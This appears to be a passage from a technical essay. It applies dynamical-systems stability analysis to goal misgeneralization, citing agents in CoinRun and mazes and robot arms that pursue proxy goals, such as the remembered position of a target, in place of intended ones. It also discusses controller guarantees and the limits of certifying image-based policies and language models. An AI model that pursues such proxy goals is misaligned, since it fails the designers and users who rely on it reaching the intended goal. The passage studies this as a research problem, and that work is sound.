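This aim is coherent and compatible with structural stability, because an attractor can move any distance without a bifurcation. Let g be the position of the goal and n any irrelevant feature of the environment. The designer wants an attractor at x*(g, n) = g, so that it moves exactly with g and doesn't respond to n, and wants its multipliers to stay well inside the unit circle throughout. The agent with a = 1 and b = 0 meets these requirements if the coin is the goal.

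However, the designer has to specify which feature is g and which is n, because the dynamics don't contain that information. Stability depends on the environment's rule T and the policy π. The reward doesn't appear in either, so changing the reward can make the right attractor the wrong one without changing any multiplier. In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, whether colour matters depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, which can't be determined by measuring the closed loop.

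The information has to come from somewhere else. A designer can reward the agent in distinguishing levels, which varied training mixes and minimax-regret training provide. A designer can also demonstrate the right behaviour after moving the goal, or label certain changes as irrelevant and train the policy to behave the same under them. Where sensors can measure the goal's position, the designer can supply it directly, as Song and colleagues do with the error and Urain and colleagues with the pot's position.

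Supplying the position directly works only if the measurement is right. A household robot has to find the bottle in a camera image, and the network that finds it can also learn a proxy. Zhang and colleagues' robot arms mostly closed their grippers where the target used to be. If such an arm had a separate vision network that reported the old position, a provably stable controller would reliably move the gripper to that wrong position.

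In the cusp model, changing h is a better remedy than changing r. If training lowers h to −1 with r = 1, only the intended attractor exists. A distribution shift would then have to raise h by 0.62 before the proxy attractor appeared, and by 1.39 before the intended one vanished. Zhang and colleagues' adjustment of π0.5 resembles a change in h, since it strengthened the influence of the object's current position relative to the remembered one. But lowering h helps only if negative values favour the intended goal, and the designer needs a test that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy to know that. Once the policy has the right goal, a larger r helps it keep that goal under shift.

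Stability methods are therefore most useful against capability failures, such as the shower controller that starts alternating between scalding and freezing. They could also help a policy that already pursues the intended goal but would stop pursuing it under a gradual shift.

### From four variables to images and text

The strongest guarantees apply to small systems with known equations. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) gives a method for designing controllers for systems whose equations include neural networks. The controller guarantees that the system returns exponentially fast to a chosen resting point from nearby states, which the paper demonstrates in a simulation with four state variables. The method replaces each nonlinear part of the system with a range of possible linear ones and looks for a controller that works for the whole range.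 This makes the problem solvable, but the method is more cautious than necessary because the range includes systems that can't occur.

*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) trains neural policies for linear systems only. It gives conditions that ensure stability, and a statistical guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured success rate is likely to be from the true one. For example, about 23,000 independent simulated runs give 99% confidence that the true failure rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. The statistical guarantee needs no equations for the policy and could extend to much larger networks. But it covers only the distribution of conditions that the runs came from, so it no longer holds under distribution shift.

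The penalty on Lyapunov exponents doesn't require a proof for each system. It was tested on systems with up to 18 state variables, while Saccani and colleagues' pair of robots has eight. These experiments used quantities such as positions, angles and velocities. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers and may not show the full state. To compute a multiplier for a policy that uses a camera, an engineer also needs to know how each movement changes the image. Limiting the policy's slope with respect to every pixel would probably be far too strict, because a policy that barely responds to any pixel can't react to a small object such as the coin.

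A further obstacle is that in many documented cases of goal misgeneralization, such as CoinRun and the mazes, the agent chooses among a few buttons, so its actions have no slope to constrain. A margin between action scores may suit these agents better. If a policy always picks the action with the highest score, its choice can't change until a shift closes the gap between the two highest scores. With scores of 2.0 and 1.5, a shift that changes each by less than 0.25 leaves the action the same. Training could widen that gap in every state the agent visits, but this would preserve the agent's current route even if it leads to the proxy.

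Language models are even harder to certify, because their context keeps growing and leaves them without a fixed point. Jones's artificial loop is an exception. It feeds back averaged token vectors and has several known saddle-nodes. An experimenter could fine-tune the smallest model to push one of those saddle-nodes further away, then check whether the margin grows as predicted. The attractors in this loop are only repeated phrases, so success would show that the method works with 896 variables, but not that it can preserve a goal.
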